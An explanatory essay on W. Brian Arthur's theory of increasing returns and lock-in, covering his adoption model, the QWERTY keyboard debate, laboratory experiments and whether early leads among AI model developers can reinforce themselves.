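# W. Brian Arthur's theory of increasing returns and lock-in, applied to AI

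## What did Arthur show about markets with increasing returns?

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out what can happen when technologies that improve with use compete for the same users. One technology may take the whole market, small accidents early in the contest may decide which one, and the winner need not be the best. Arthur developed the theory at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, outside Vienna, and then at Stanford University. People who study artificial intelligence have taken it up because early leads in AI models, chips and standards might become hard to reverse in the same way.

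### Several outcomes and no way to choose

Textbook economics relies on diminishing returns. *Increasing Returns*, a short summary of Arthur's theory, gives the example of Norwegian hydroelectricity. As good dam sites run out, each further dam costs more, so oil keeps part of the market. Such a market settles at one outcome, which an economist who knows costs and preferences can predict. If a product instead gets cheaper or better as its use spreads, several outcomes become possible. Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that when several firms have increasing returns, one will end up with the industry, but he could not say which, beyond "whichever firm first gets a good start".

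Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gave a more everyday example. Cars arrive on an island that has no rule of the road, and the drivers do not care whether they keep left or right. At first they use both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everybody adopts it, but an observer cannot predict which side that will be from the drivers or the cars. Arthur proposed including chance events in the model by treating the development of a market as a random process. An economist can then calculate how likely each outcome is, even without knowing which one will occur.

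Journals were slow to accept the idea. In the preface to *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, Arthur (1994) recalls a 1987 lunch where one respected Berkeley economist told him that increasing returns did not exist, and another added that if they did, economists could not allow them. Arthur submitted his 1983 working paper to the *American Economic Review* twice, to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and to the *Economic Journal*. The *Economic Journal* published it after a second appeal, as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The paper is also chapter 2 of the 1994 book, which collects papers Arthur wrote between 1982 and 1992.

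Other economists were also working on increasing returns at the time. According to Paul Krugman's *An Increasing Returns Chronology*, Paul Romer finished a dissertation on increasing returns and growth in 1983, the year of Arthur's working paper, while Krugman and Elhanan Helpman were starting a synthesis of a trade theory that already used increasing returns. Arthur's contribution was narrower. He provided a way to follow, step by step, how chance leads to one outcome out of several.

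### Terms that overlap

*Increasing returns to adoption* means that a technology becomes more valuable to the next user as more people adopt it. Arthur expected this mainly because experience with a technology helps people improve it. Supersonic aircraft, for instance, improved quickly once designers had experience of them in the air. *Economies of scale* means that each unit costs the producer less as output grows, for example because one expensive factory or AI training run serves many customers. Economies of scale lead to increasing returns to adoption only if buyers get some of the benefit, through lower prices or better quality. In his *Foreword* to Arthur's book, Kenneth Arrow (1994) stressed that learning by use depends on past use, unlike static returns to scale, such as a bigger tank needing less material for each unit of capacity.

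A *network effect* exists when a product is worth more to each user because others use it or build for it. Unlike a well-tested engine, a telephone is useless to someone who owns the only one. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* places learning on the supply side of a market and network effects on the demand side. Either can produce increasing returns to adoption.

*Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on preferences and costs. Increasing returns are one possible cause, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, showed that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. With a fixed budget or a shortage of land, for example, one choice can crowd out later ones without increasing returns.

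*Tipping* is the shift of a contested market towards one option once that option is far enough ahead. *Lock-in* is the state that follows, in which new adopters all choose the leader, even those who would otherwise prefer its rival. In Arthur's model, the market locks in because each newcomer picks whichever option is best for them when they choose. Adopters never move from one option to another, so this kind of lock-in does not require *switching costs*, which are what a user must spend or give up to make such a move.

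### The adoption model

Two new technologies, A and B, can each replace an obsolete one. People come to the market one at a time, each when their old equipment gives out, and must choose A or B on the spot and keep it. Half of them are R-types, who have a natural preference for A, and half are S-types, who have a natural preference for B. All of them know exactly what both technologies offer at that moment, and the offer depends on how many people have chosen each one already:

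| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of technologies A and B. The a and b terms are the payoffs each type would get from a technology that nobody had used yet, and r and s measure how much each adoption adds to that payoff.

An outside observer knows everything in the table but not the order in which people's old machines will break down. To the observer, the next arrival is therefore equally likely to be an R or an S, even though nothing in the model has to be random in itself. Arthur calls circumstances too fine for the observer to see *small events*.

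Suppose R-types value A 4.5 above B, S-types value B 2.5 above A, and each adoption adds 1 to the payoff of the technology chosen (r = s = 1). Then choices depend only on A's lead in adoptions, d = n_A − n_B. An R-type gets 4.5 + d more from A than from B, so it chooses A until B is 5 ahead. An S-type gets d − 2.5 more from A than from B, so it chooses B until A is 3 ahead. Between those limits, each type chooses the technology it prefers, and the lead rises by one when an R-type arrives and falls by one when an S-type arrives. The lead therefore follows a random walk, as if a coin toss decided each step.

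The walk is certain to reach one of the limits eventually. When A leads by 3, the S-types start choosing A too, so every later arrival adds to its lead and strengthens the case for choosing it. When B leads by 5, the R-types start choosing B. Mathematicians call such limits absorbing barriers. The order of arrival alone can decide which one locks in. With five R-types and five S-types, A locks in if three of the R-types come first, and B locks in if the five S-types come first.

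The odds follow from a short calculation. Write p(d) for the chance that A ends up with the market when its lead is d. The next arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so

p(d) = ½ p(d + 1) + ½ p(d − 1).

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, which means that p rises in a straight line, from 0 at d = −5 to 1 at d = 3. Hence p(d) = (d + 5)/8. From a level start A wins with probability 5/8, and from a lead of 2 with probability 7/8. The average number of adoptions until lock-in, T(d), obeys the same rule with one adoption added:

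T(d) = 1 + ½ T(d + 1) + ½ T(d − 1).

The expected number of further adoptions before lock-in, T(d), is zero at both barriers, so T(d) = (3 − d)(d + 5). This gives an average of 15 adoptions from a level start and 7 from a lead of 2. One time in eight, the first three arrivals are all R-types and the market locks in after three adoptions.

In general, A's chance is its distance from B's barrier divided by the distance between the barriers. A technology does well if its own supporters are stubborn and its rival's are easy to win over. (Anyone checking this against the literature should take care. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* prints B's chance as A's in the even-odds case, and Arthur's 1983 paper appears to do the same. At A's own barrier, A's chance has to be 1.)

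Chance matters less when one type is more common. If 60% of arrivals are R-types, the walk drifts towards A. From a level start, A then has about a 90% probability of winning, according to the standard formula for a biased coin.

### Four properties

When popularity does not make a technology more attractive (constant returns, r = s = 0), R-types in the same model always choose A, S-types always choose B, and there are no barriers. The typical lead still grows, but only with the square root of the number of adoptions. After 1,000 adoptions it is about 32, which leaves A's share within about two percentage points of 50%. After a million, A's share typically differs from 50% by only 0.05 percentage points.

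With diminishing returns (say r = s = −1), popularity puts people off. R-types desert A once it leads by 5, S-types desert B once it leads by 3, and the lead bounces between those limits for ever. Arthur compared the three cases on four properties:

| | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always efficient | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always responsive to small policy changes | No | Yes | No |
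| Predictable market shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ergodic (chance events average out) | Yes | Yes | No |

A process is *ergodic* if different runs of small events almost certainly lead to the same final shares. Coin tosses are ergodic, and so are the markets with constant and diminishing returns, where any ordinary queue of adopters ends in an even split. Markets with increasing returns are not, because the early part of the queue permanently determines the result. An observer can therefore be sure that one technology will take the market and can put A's odds at 5 in 8, but a forecast of A's final share will be either right or off by the entire market. Arthur warned historians that under increasing returns, a technology's win is poor evidence that it was superior from the start.

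Inflexibility is easiest to see with a subsidy. Pay everyone 1 to choose B from the outset, and the R-types' preference for A shrinks to 3.5 while the S-types' preference for B grows to 3.5. Both barriers now stand at 4, and A's chance falls from 5/8 to 1/2. The same payment after A has pulled 20 ahead changes nobody's choice. By then the subsidy must exceed 17.5 to win back even the S-types, and 24.5 to win the R-types as well. If the government does pay more than 24.5, and keeps it up for 25 adoptions, it hands the whole market to B. Arthur described a policy of keeping two such technologies in balance as a razor's edge, since a small subsidy achieves nothing and a large one drives out the former leader. His advice was to tilt the process early, if the government has a clear favourite at all. He admitted that it often will not, because the eventual returns to a young technology are hard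 to know. (Constant returns score a "no" on this property for a duller reason: tastes alone decide, and a tiny subsidy does not outweigh them.)

A market can reach an inefficient outcome even when chance plays no part. Puffert reproduces a case from Arthur's 1989 article in which everybody has the same tastes. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, and the payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. The first person chooses A, which improves A, so the next person chooses it too, and nobody adopts B. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if all 90 people had chosen it. Each person chose the technology with the higher payoff at the time, and nobody had a reason to accept a lower payoff to improve B for later adopters.

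The example with two types is harder to judge. Compared with an equally large market for B, a market for A is worth 4.5 more to each R-type and 2.5 less to each S-type. If these gains and losses can be added together, A is the better outcome, and the market fails to reach it three times in eight. But S-types are better off when B wins, and as Puffert points out, no technology in the basic model is best for everybody. The model's random walk shows that history can determine which technology wins. The claim that history can leave everyone worse off rests on the particular payoffs in the other example.

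### Where the result weakens

Lock-in in this example depends largely on payoffs that rise without end. If each technology stops improving after its second adoption, popularity can add at most 2 to its payoff, which is less than either type's attachment to its favourite. Both technologies then survive and split the market evenly. If improvement continues until the fourth adoption, popularity can win over the S-types (4 is more than 2.5) but never the R-types (4 is less than 4.5), so B cannot take the market. A takes it only by pulling far enough ahead before B gets its second adopter, which happens in 7 cases out of 32. Arthur had noticed in 1983 that, in general, once the gains from learning run out, adoption comes to resemble the case of constant returns, and the technologies can share the market. The remaining room for improvement and the differences in users' needs therefore matter as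 much as who is ahead.

The urn models in the 1994 book show that shared markets can also be stable when popularity still affects sales. The urn holds a white ball for each adoption of A and a black ball for each adoption of B. The chance that the next ball is white is a function f(x) of the current white share x. The share tends to rise where f(x) is greater than x and fall where it is smaller. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, proved that the share converges to a stable point where f(x) equals x, meaning a point it tends to return to after a small disturbance. The possible outcomes therefore depend on the shape of f, and Dosi and Kaniovski (1993), in *The Method of Generalized Urn Scheme*, work through several shapes. If each buyer asks three earlier buyers and copies the majority, a 60% share gives A a 64.8% chance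 of the next sale, an even split is unstable, and one technology takes the whole market. If buyers respond to price, and each firm cuts its price while it is growing but raises it beyond a certain share, there can be two stable points, with both technologies still in use at each. Chance may still decide between, say, a 70–30 split and a 30–70 one, so the market is path-dependent without becoming a monopoly.

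Expectations can push the other way, towards earlier lock-in. Arthur's adopters consider only past adoptions, which suits equipment whose design is fixed at purchase. Someone choosing a technical standard also cares how many people will be using it in five years. Arthur suggested in 1983 that even a poorly supported belief about which technology will win can then fulfil itself, and the 1989 article added that rational expectations can make lock-in worse. Suppose everyone in the worked example believes from the start that A will prevail, and future users matter enough to outweigh the S-types' preference of 2.5 for B. The S-types then choose A from the first day, and the belief comes true. A belief that B will prevail might also come true if R-types cared enough about future users of B. Such beliefs can also be well founded. An S-type who arrives when A leads by 2, and who knows that A already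 has a 7 in 8 chance of winning, may have good reason to choose A at once. That lowers A's barrier from a lead of 3 to a lead of 2, which gives the first few arrivals still more influence.

The model also lets each adopter choose only once. Adopters cannot wait for a technology to improve, switch later, or use A and B side by side, which economists call *multi-homing*. Each of these options would give a trailing technology more chances to gain adopters.

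Arthur also assumed that A and B are open to all, with no owner setting a price, and noted that patented techniques and trade secrets do not fit this assumption. If B had an owner, that owner could respond to A's lead of 3 with a discount of slightly more than 0.5 and keep the S-types. A's owner could then offer its own discount, and the result would depend on the two firms' money and foresight as well as on who happened to arrive first. At the end of the 1983 paper, Arthur left strategic behaviour, waiting and dependence on future choices as open questions. The 1994 book includes a chapter on pricing that he wrote with Andrzej Ruszczynski. He also left open whether any part of the actual economy behaves like the model.

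## Do markets get stuck with worse technologies?

Economists have debated this question mainly through the history of QWERTY, the standard English layout for typewriter keyboards. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, presented it as a case where competition had led to the wrong design, which then persisted.

### The keyboard story

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Each letter sat on a metal typebar that swung up to strike the paper from below, out of the typist's sight. If a bar stuck near the printing point, every further keystroke printed the same letter again, and the typist could see the mistake only by lifting the carriage. Sholes spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to make the bars jam less often. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics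 finished the layout. Sales were poor, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

Rival firms soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to clash. Some came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY too. David attributed this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on Remington's keyboard. He thought three conditions then produced lock-in.

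David's first condition was technical interrelatedness. A typewriter was worth little to an office that could not hire people who knew its layout. He called the second condition economies of scale, though he was describing a network effect. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists had reason to learn QWERTY, which gave other offices more reason to buy the machines. The third was "quasi-irreversibility" of investment. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so the manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David used Arthur's adoption model to argue that Remington's small early lead might have been enough for QWERTY to win, especially once people expected it to.

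David cited the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s as evidence that the market had settled on a worse design. The US Navy had concluded from experiments in the 1940s that typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

### What the typing trials found

That evidence was weak. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, went back to the typing experiments and concluded that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". The two economists retold their findings for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which covers these trials:

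| Trial | Typists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak, 18 given more training on QWERTY | Dvorak group gained 75% in speed after 83 hours, QWERTY group 28% |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 on Dvorak, 10 on QWERTY | Dvorak group took over 100 hours to regain its old speed, then improved more slowly than the QWERTY group |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 on Dvorak | 2.6% faster than their old QWERTY speed after 104 hours |
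| Oregon State University, 1978 | Dvorak only | Up to 97.6% of their old QWERTY speed after 100 hours |

The Navy result is less decisive than it looks because the experimenters measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, because three of the QWERTY typists had started at a net speed of zero. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Nobody recorded how the experimenters had picked the QWERTY typists, or whether their machines were newly overhauled like those of the Dvorak group. Dvorak stood to profit from his patent and was also the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies. Earle Strong, who ran the 1956 trial, reported that Dvorak had conducted the Navy experiment himself.

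Strong's own trial was small, but he matched the two groups for skill and trained them in parallel. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited found an advantage for Dvorak of 2% to 6% at most. At 4%, a typist who spent 100 hours retraining would need about 2,600 hours of typing, or more than a year of full-time work, to make up the time. The Navy's figure was ten days.

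All four trials retrained people who already knew QWERTY, so they are good evidence on whether to switch now but much poorer evidence on whether beginners in the 1890s learned the best layout available. On the second question, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that QWERTY had to compete with other keyboards. One popular account credits QWERTY's victory to a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, which a Remington typist won. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many other contests, including one that August in which a man typed 126 words a minute on a Caligraph, a machine with a different keyboard. Puffert objects that this doesn't address David's argument, which rested on independent schools and manuals that taught touch typing on QWERTY first. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but they gave no evidence that any did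 so in the years that mattered. QWERTY may therefore owe its victory to an early accident of teaching even if Dvorak's keyboard is no better.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In *An Overview of Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1997) distinguish three degrees of path dependence to clarify what would count as a market failure. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one day and keeps doing so for life. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know, but later regret the choice when it is expensive to change. In the third, the outcome is worse than one that people could have recognised and reached at a cost below the gain. The inefficiency in this third case is remediable, a criterion they took from the economist Oliver Williamson.

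The keyboard could fall under any of the three degrees. If Dvorak's layout is no better, QWERTY is a first-degree case. If Dvorak's is slightly better, but nobody could have known that in the 1890s and retraining now costs more than it returns, the case is second-degree. The Navy's wartime report mattered so much because, if it had been right about the ten days, every large typing pool in the country would have been passing up an enormous profit, and QWERTY would be a third-degree case.

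Margolis and Liebowitz count only the third degree as market failure, because only in that case could anyone have done better. A government in the 1890s would have known no more about future keyboards than the typewriter companies did, and one today would have to pay for the retraining like everybody else. They argue that the first two degrees are ordinary consequences of durable goods and imperfect information, which economists had long included in their models.

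They also doubted that third-degree cases would last, since somebody could profit by ending them. In Arthur's example, everybody adopts A, whose payoff starts at 10, although B starts at 4 and improves three times as fast. If a firm owned B and sold it at cost, it could win the first buyer with a discount of 6 and later buyers with smaller ones, until B had 20 users and matched A without a discount. The discounts would add up to 63. The firm could then charge extra for B's growing advantage and recover the 63 by the 41st sale.

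The plan works only if the firm knows how fast B will improve and can persuade its lenders. Puffert points out that people in the historical cases typically lacked such foresight, and Arrow had said in his foreword that Arthur's approach applies where expectations rest on limited information. Under the three-degree scheme, a mistake made for lack of foresight is second-degree, so it doesn't count as a market failure, though it may still be very expensive.

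### David's reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, rejected the scheme altogether. He defined a process as path-dependent if its long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its own history. This definition does not require a bad outcome. The rule of the road on Arthur's island is path-dependent, and nobody there is worse off for it. David said that he and Arthur used "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a stable state it cannot leave without an outside shock. That state may be the best available, as good as the others, or one that everybody would rather have avoided.

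David thought third-degree path dependence was close to a contradiction. If everyone would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of organising it, rational people would already have organised it. On this view, Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that serious cases are rare follows from how they defined them. David also asked where the costs of escape come from. Once a technology has spread through an economy, leaving it may cost more than it is worth, in which case nothing is wrong by the test of remediability. But people might have avoided much of that cost by choosing differently at the start, or by keeping their options open for longer. His example was the software that programmers had to repair before the year 2000, whose date formats would have been trivial to design differently originally.

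David is right about the definition, and his point about timing matters to anyone who has to decide early. But that does not justify his first article, which said that competition had driven the industry to "the wrong system" and cited the Navy's figures in support. Liebowitz and Margolis were criticizing a claim he had actually made, and their criticism is still valid.

### Was QWERTY an accident at all?

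In a 2013 article, *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins*, Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, argued that Sholes placed letters that rarely meet in English words, such as F and V, on neighbouring typebars. Neighbouring typebars were the most likely to jam, and with 26 letters on 44 typebars, some letters had to be neighbours. Kay's *QWERTY and the search for optimality* repeats the main test, which counts how often a text uses neighbouring letters in succession. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a text of 145,000 words, the count was 146 for a QWERTY machine and 2,358 for Dvorak's layout on the same machine. His *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* reports the same kind of search on Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, using a later Remington. The counts were 158 for QWERTY, 5,099 for Dvorak and 9,649 for an alphabetical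 keyboard.

This is strong evidence that QWERTY suited the early machines. It is less clear whether it counts against path dependence, and Kay seems to have changed his mind about that. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay 2011), an earlier paper that also used text searches, found the evidence "strongly supportive" of David and Arthur. By the late 1890s manufacturers were selling typewriters that printed in full view of the typist, so there was much less reason to keep certain letters apart, but the layout stayed. France kept its AZERTY variant, which Kay found well adapted to French letter pairs on the old typebars. Both layouts are now used on keyboards that have no typebars.

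Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, try to explain QWERTY's survival without path dependence. They studied about 600 letters and other documents from Sholes's circle and tested QWERTY against ten other arrangements that also kept common letter pairs apart. QWERTY did at least as well as each of them at making typists alternate hands, which speeds up typing. They add that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard in software, but hardly anyone does because the gain is too small to justify the trouble. This is a good argument against calling QWERTY a costly mistake but a weaker one against path dependence, since the trouble of relearning exists only because people learned QWERTY first.

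In a published comment on Kay's 2013 article, Arthur called the keyboard a rallying point for a larger dispute and, as Kay reports, a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. He thought the correct question was "whether economic markets can lock in to inferior outcomes". *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a blog post hostile to both David and Arthur, quotes the passage to show that the two disagreed about the purpose of their theory. The post has a point, since David wanted to defend history as a cause, while Arthur still cared whether markets could settle on worse outcomes.

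### Two experiments

Researchers can't rerun the history of the keyboard, but they can test for lock-in by running a small market many times in a laboratory. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms, one better than the other. In sixty iterations, the participants never got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a substantial head start. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, took the result as further reason to think this kind of lock-in has no economic significance.

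That goes too far. No failures in sixty independent attempts would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. More importantly, people in a laboratory don't have to give up years of training or replace equipment to switch. The experiment does show that a head start alone doesn't necessarily trap people who can see a better option and easily switch to it.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested whether seeing other people's choices makes a song's success less predictable. They built a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download those they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each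 song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

The worlds produced different hits. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, which made popularity easier to see, the results became more unequal and less predictable. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. The experiment is direct evidence for Arthur's claim that identical markets can produce different winners, though it doesn't show lock-in, because a listener lost nothing by ignoring the crowd. It is also compatible with Hossain and Morgan's result, since small events may determine which of several similar options wins much more easily than they can keep a clearly worse one in place.

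### How lock-ins end

Markets most often escape lock-in when a new technology changes what people are competing over. In a 1996 *Harvard Business Review* article, Arthur wrote that technology comes in waves, and that a lock-in like that of DOS, Microsoft's early operating system, lasts only as long as its wave. David gave the example of microwave transmission, which in the 1950s began to undermine the regulations that protected AT&T's hold on American telephones. He warned against concluding from this that lock-in is harmless, because such shocks do not reach every part of the economy at the same time. QWERTY outlived the typebar, the typewriter and the typing pool because each new machine still had to suit people who knew the old layout.

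Converters let people change one part of a system without changing the rest. In the 1890s, rotary converters let power companies supply direct-current equipment from alternating-current stations, so customers could keep their motors while the network changed. Compatibility with older products has much the same effect. According to Reason, moving from DOS to the Macintosh meant throwing out a lot of hardware, while moving to Windows did not. Microsoft kept its place in the market even after DOS declined.

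Lock-in also weakens when more users no longer raise the leading technology's payoff, because newcomers then have a fixed payoff to beat. If the leader's payoff levels off at 19, a newcomer with no users can win the next sale by offering a payoff of 20.

Where none of this happens, people can agree to switch together. Sweden used to drive on the left, although its neighbours on land drove on the right. Voters rejected a change by a large majority in 1955, but Parliament approved it in 1963. After four years of preparation, the whole country changed sides on 3 September 1967.

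## Can an early lead in AI models reinforce itself?

The competing technologies in Arthur's theory had no owners, whereas AI models belong to firms that set prices, raise money and react to one another. These firms compete to sell *foundation models*, large AI models that can be adapted to many uses, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic). Arthur discussed AI in a 2017 article for McKinsey Quarterly, *Where is technology taking the economy?*, but his main concern there was how an economy that needs fewer workers should share out what it produces. Other writers have argued that a lead in AI models reinforces itself.

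People who argue that an early lead can reinforce itself point to five feedback loops, which run through data, revenue, partners, switching costs and research. Some of these are increasing returns to adoption, while others can protect a leader in a different way.

### Learning from users

People's conversations with a chatbot show its developer where the model fails. The developer trains a better version, which attracts more people. This is increasing returns to adoption in Arthur's sense, and close to the learning by use that he had in mind. Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, ranked three kinds of model by the strength of such returns:

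| Kind of model | Returns | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| General models for the public | Strong | Later users teach the model less than early ones |
| Models for one industry | Moderate | The lessons are little use in other industries |
| Personal models | Small | Tuning for one person does little for anyone else |

They expected a few firms to dominate general models, different leaders to emerge in different industries, and competition in personal models to stay intense.

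Even the strong returns level off. Suppose a developer estimates what people want from its users' ratings, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, as in simple sampling. A firm with 1,000 users has an error of about 3%, against 10% for a rival with 100. With 10 million users against 1 million, the errors are about 0.03% and 0.1%. The larger firm still has ten times as many users, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in error.

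Sceptics conclude that data is not a lasting barrier to entry. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had much protection from new competitors. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, rejected the engineer's conclusion, but they too thought network effects were minor compared with economies of scale. They also noted that developers can replace some human data with data that models generate. Generating this data takes computing power, so a firm that relies on it may still run short of chips. User data probably matters most for new or unusual tasks, where developers have seen few examples and can still learn a lot from each new one.

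### Money for the next model

Users also bring revenue, which pays for the next training run. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost over $100 million to train, while answering one more question costs very little. A training cost of $100 million comes to $100 per customer with 1 million customers, but only $1 with 100 million. Such economies of scale count as increasing returns to adoption only if customers share in the gain.

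For any single model, the saving soon runs out, since once the cost has fallen to $1 per customer, a firm can save at most $1 more on each. An early lead keeps reinforcing itself only if each new model costs far more than the last, so that firms with little revenue drop out. Schrepel and Pentland add that large firms can pay for exclusive data that small firms cannot afford, such as the archives of Reddit and Stack Overflow.

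Revenue has grown quickly enough to pay for much larger models. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. But Anthropic, which started behind OpenAI, was increasing its revenue about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Investors will fund a promising challenger before it has much revenue, and Google can pay for Gemini out of its other businesses, so a company that trails in sales can still have the money to compete.

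### Partners and stored history

A popular model attracts companies that want to build on it, and their products make it more useful. This network effect is a form of increasing returns to adoption. Vipra and Korinek give the example of tutorials, which tend to cover the most widely used model. The benefit levels off once the main tools and partners are in place, and partners can also work with rival models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenRouter, an online marketplace, lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one interface. Schrepel and Pentland thought firms with an existing audience would benefit most, because they can add a model to products people already use. If so, the advantage comes from an older lead in search or office software and may help a latecomer to AI.

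The fourth loop makes existing customers less likely to switch. A chatbot that remembers a user's projects, or an AI agent connected to a company's files and software, is hard to replace. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish learning across users, which improves a product for everybody, from learning within one user's history, which improves it only for that user. Within-user learning raises switching costs but gives new customers no reason to prefer the leader, so it is not a form of increasing returns to adoption. Its benefits may level off slowly, because the history grows for as long as the customer stays.

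Switching costs complicate Schrepel and Pentland's ranking. Personal models have small returns because one person's tuning is little use to others, but the person would lose that tuning by leaving. Schrepel and Pentland's forecast of intense competition depends on people being able to take their data with them. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that switching costs for businesses could rise as agents become part of companies' IT systems and security becomes a larger concern.

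### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can use its best model to write code and run experiments, and so build a better model sooner. This loop can run inside one firm without any adopters, so Arthur's model of increasing returns to adoption does not describe it. Paying customers may still help fund the computers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence of how much AI now speeds up AI development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on the assessment. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power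 did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If those figures are right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far.

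A faster pace does not by itself lengthen a lead. Suppose a rival is six months behind, with progress measured in months of work at the old pace. If only the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows from 6 months to 18 after a year. If both firms double their speed, the gap in work stays at 6 months, but the rival reaches the leader's present position in three months instead of six. METR measured only one company's pace, which is not enough to determine which case applies. Competitors can buy access to a released model and use it in their own research, so the leader should gain most from models it keeps to itself.

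### A few firms or one lasting leader?

Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve it more cheaply than several. If five firms each train a leading model, they pay for much the same work five times. Latecomers must also compete for scarce chips, data and researchers. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among less capable models, which cost less to train. They thought the first firm would have to keep spending on research, marketing and distribution to stay ahead.

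This is a good argument for expecting few firms, but lock-in requires the same firm to stay ahead. A market might have room for only three leading developers and still change leaders every few months.

An early lead did not reinforce itself on OpenRouter in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model typically held first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February. Some of this turnover came from firms replacing their own models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and other companies' models were barely affected. A firm can therefore keep its customers while quickly replacing its models, but the ranking of firms changed too. Anthropic reached about 50% of use early in the year, Google passed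 40% by midyear, and xAI, the maker of Grok, took share from both after it released a cheap coding model in August.

Turnover is especially likely on OpenRouter because its business is to make switching easy. Its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies, and nearly half of recent use was for programming. Its data also exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. The result is strong evidence that nothing in the models themselves prevents customers from switching, but it provides little evidence about customers with years of stored history.

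The same study found more inertia among firms that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In any given month, more than half of them used a single model, and most of the rest relied on one model for over 90% of their use. The data end in June 2025 and cover mostly OpenAI's models. A firm that used an OpenAI model on Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to have only one supplier.

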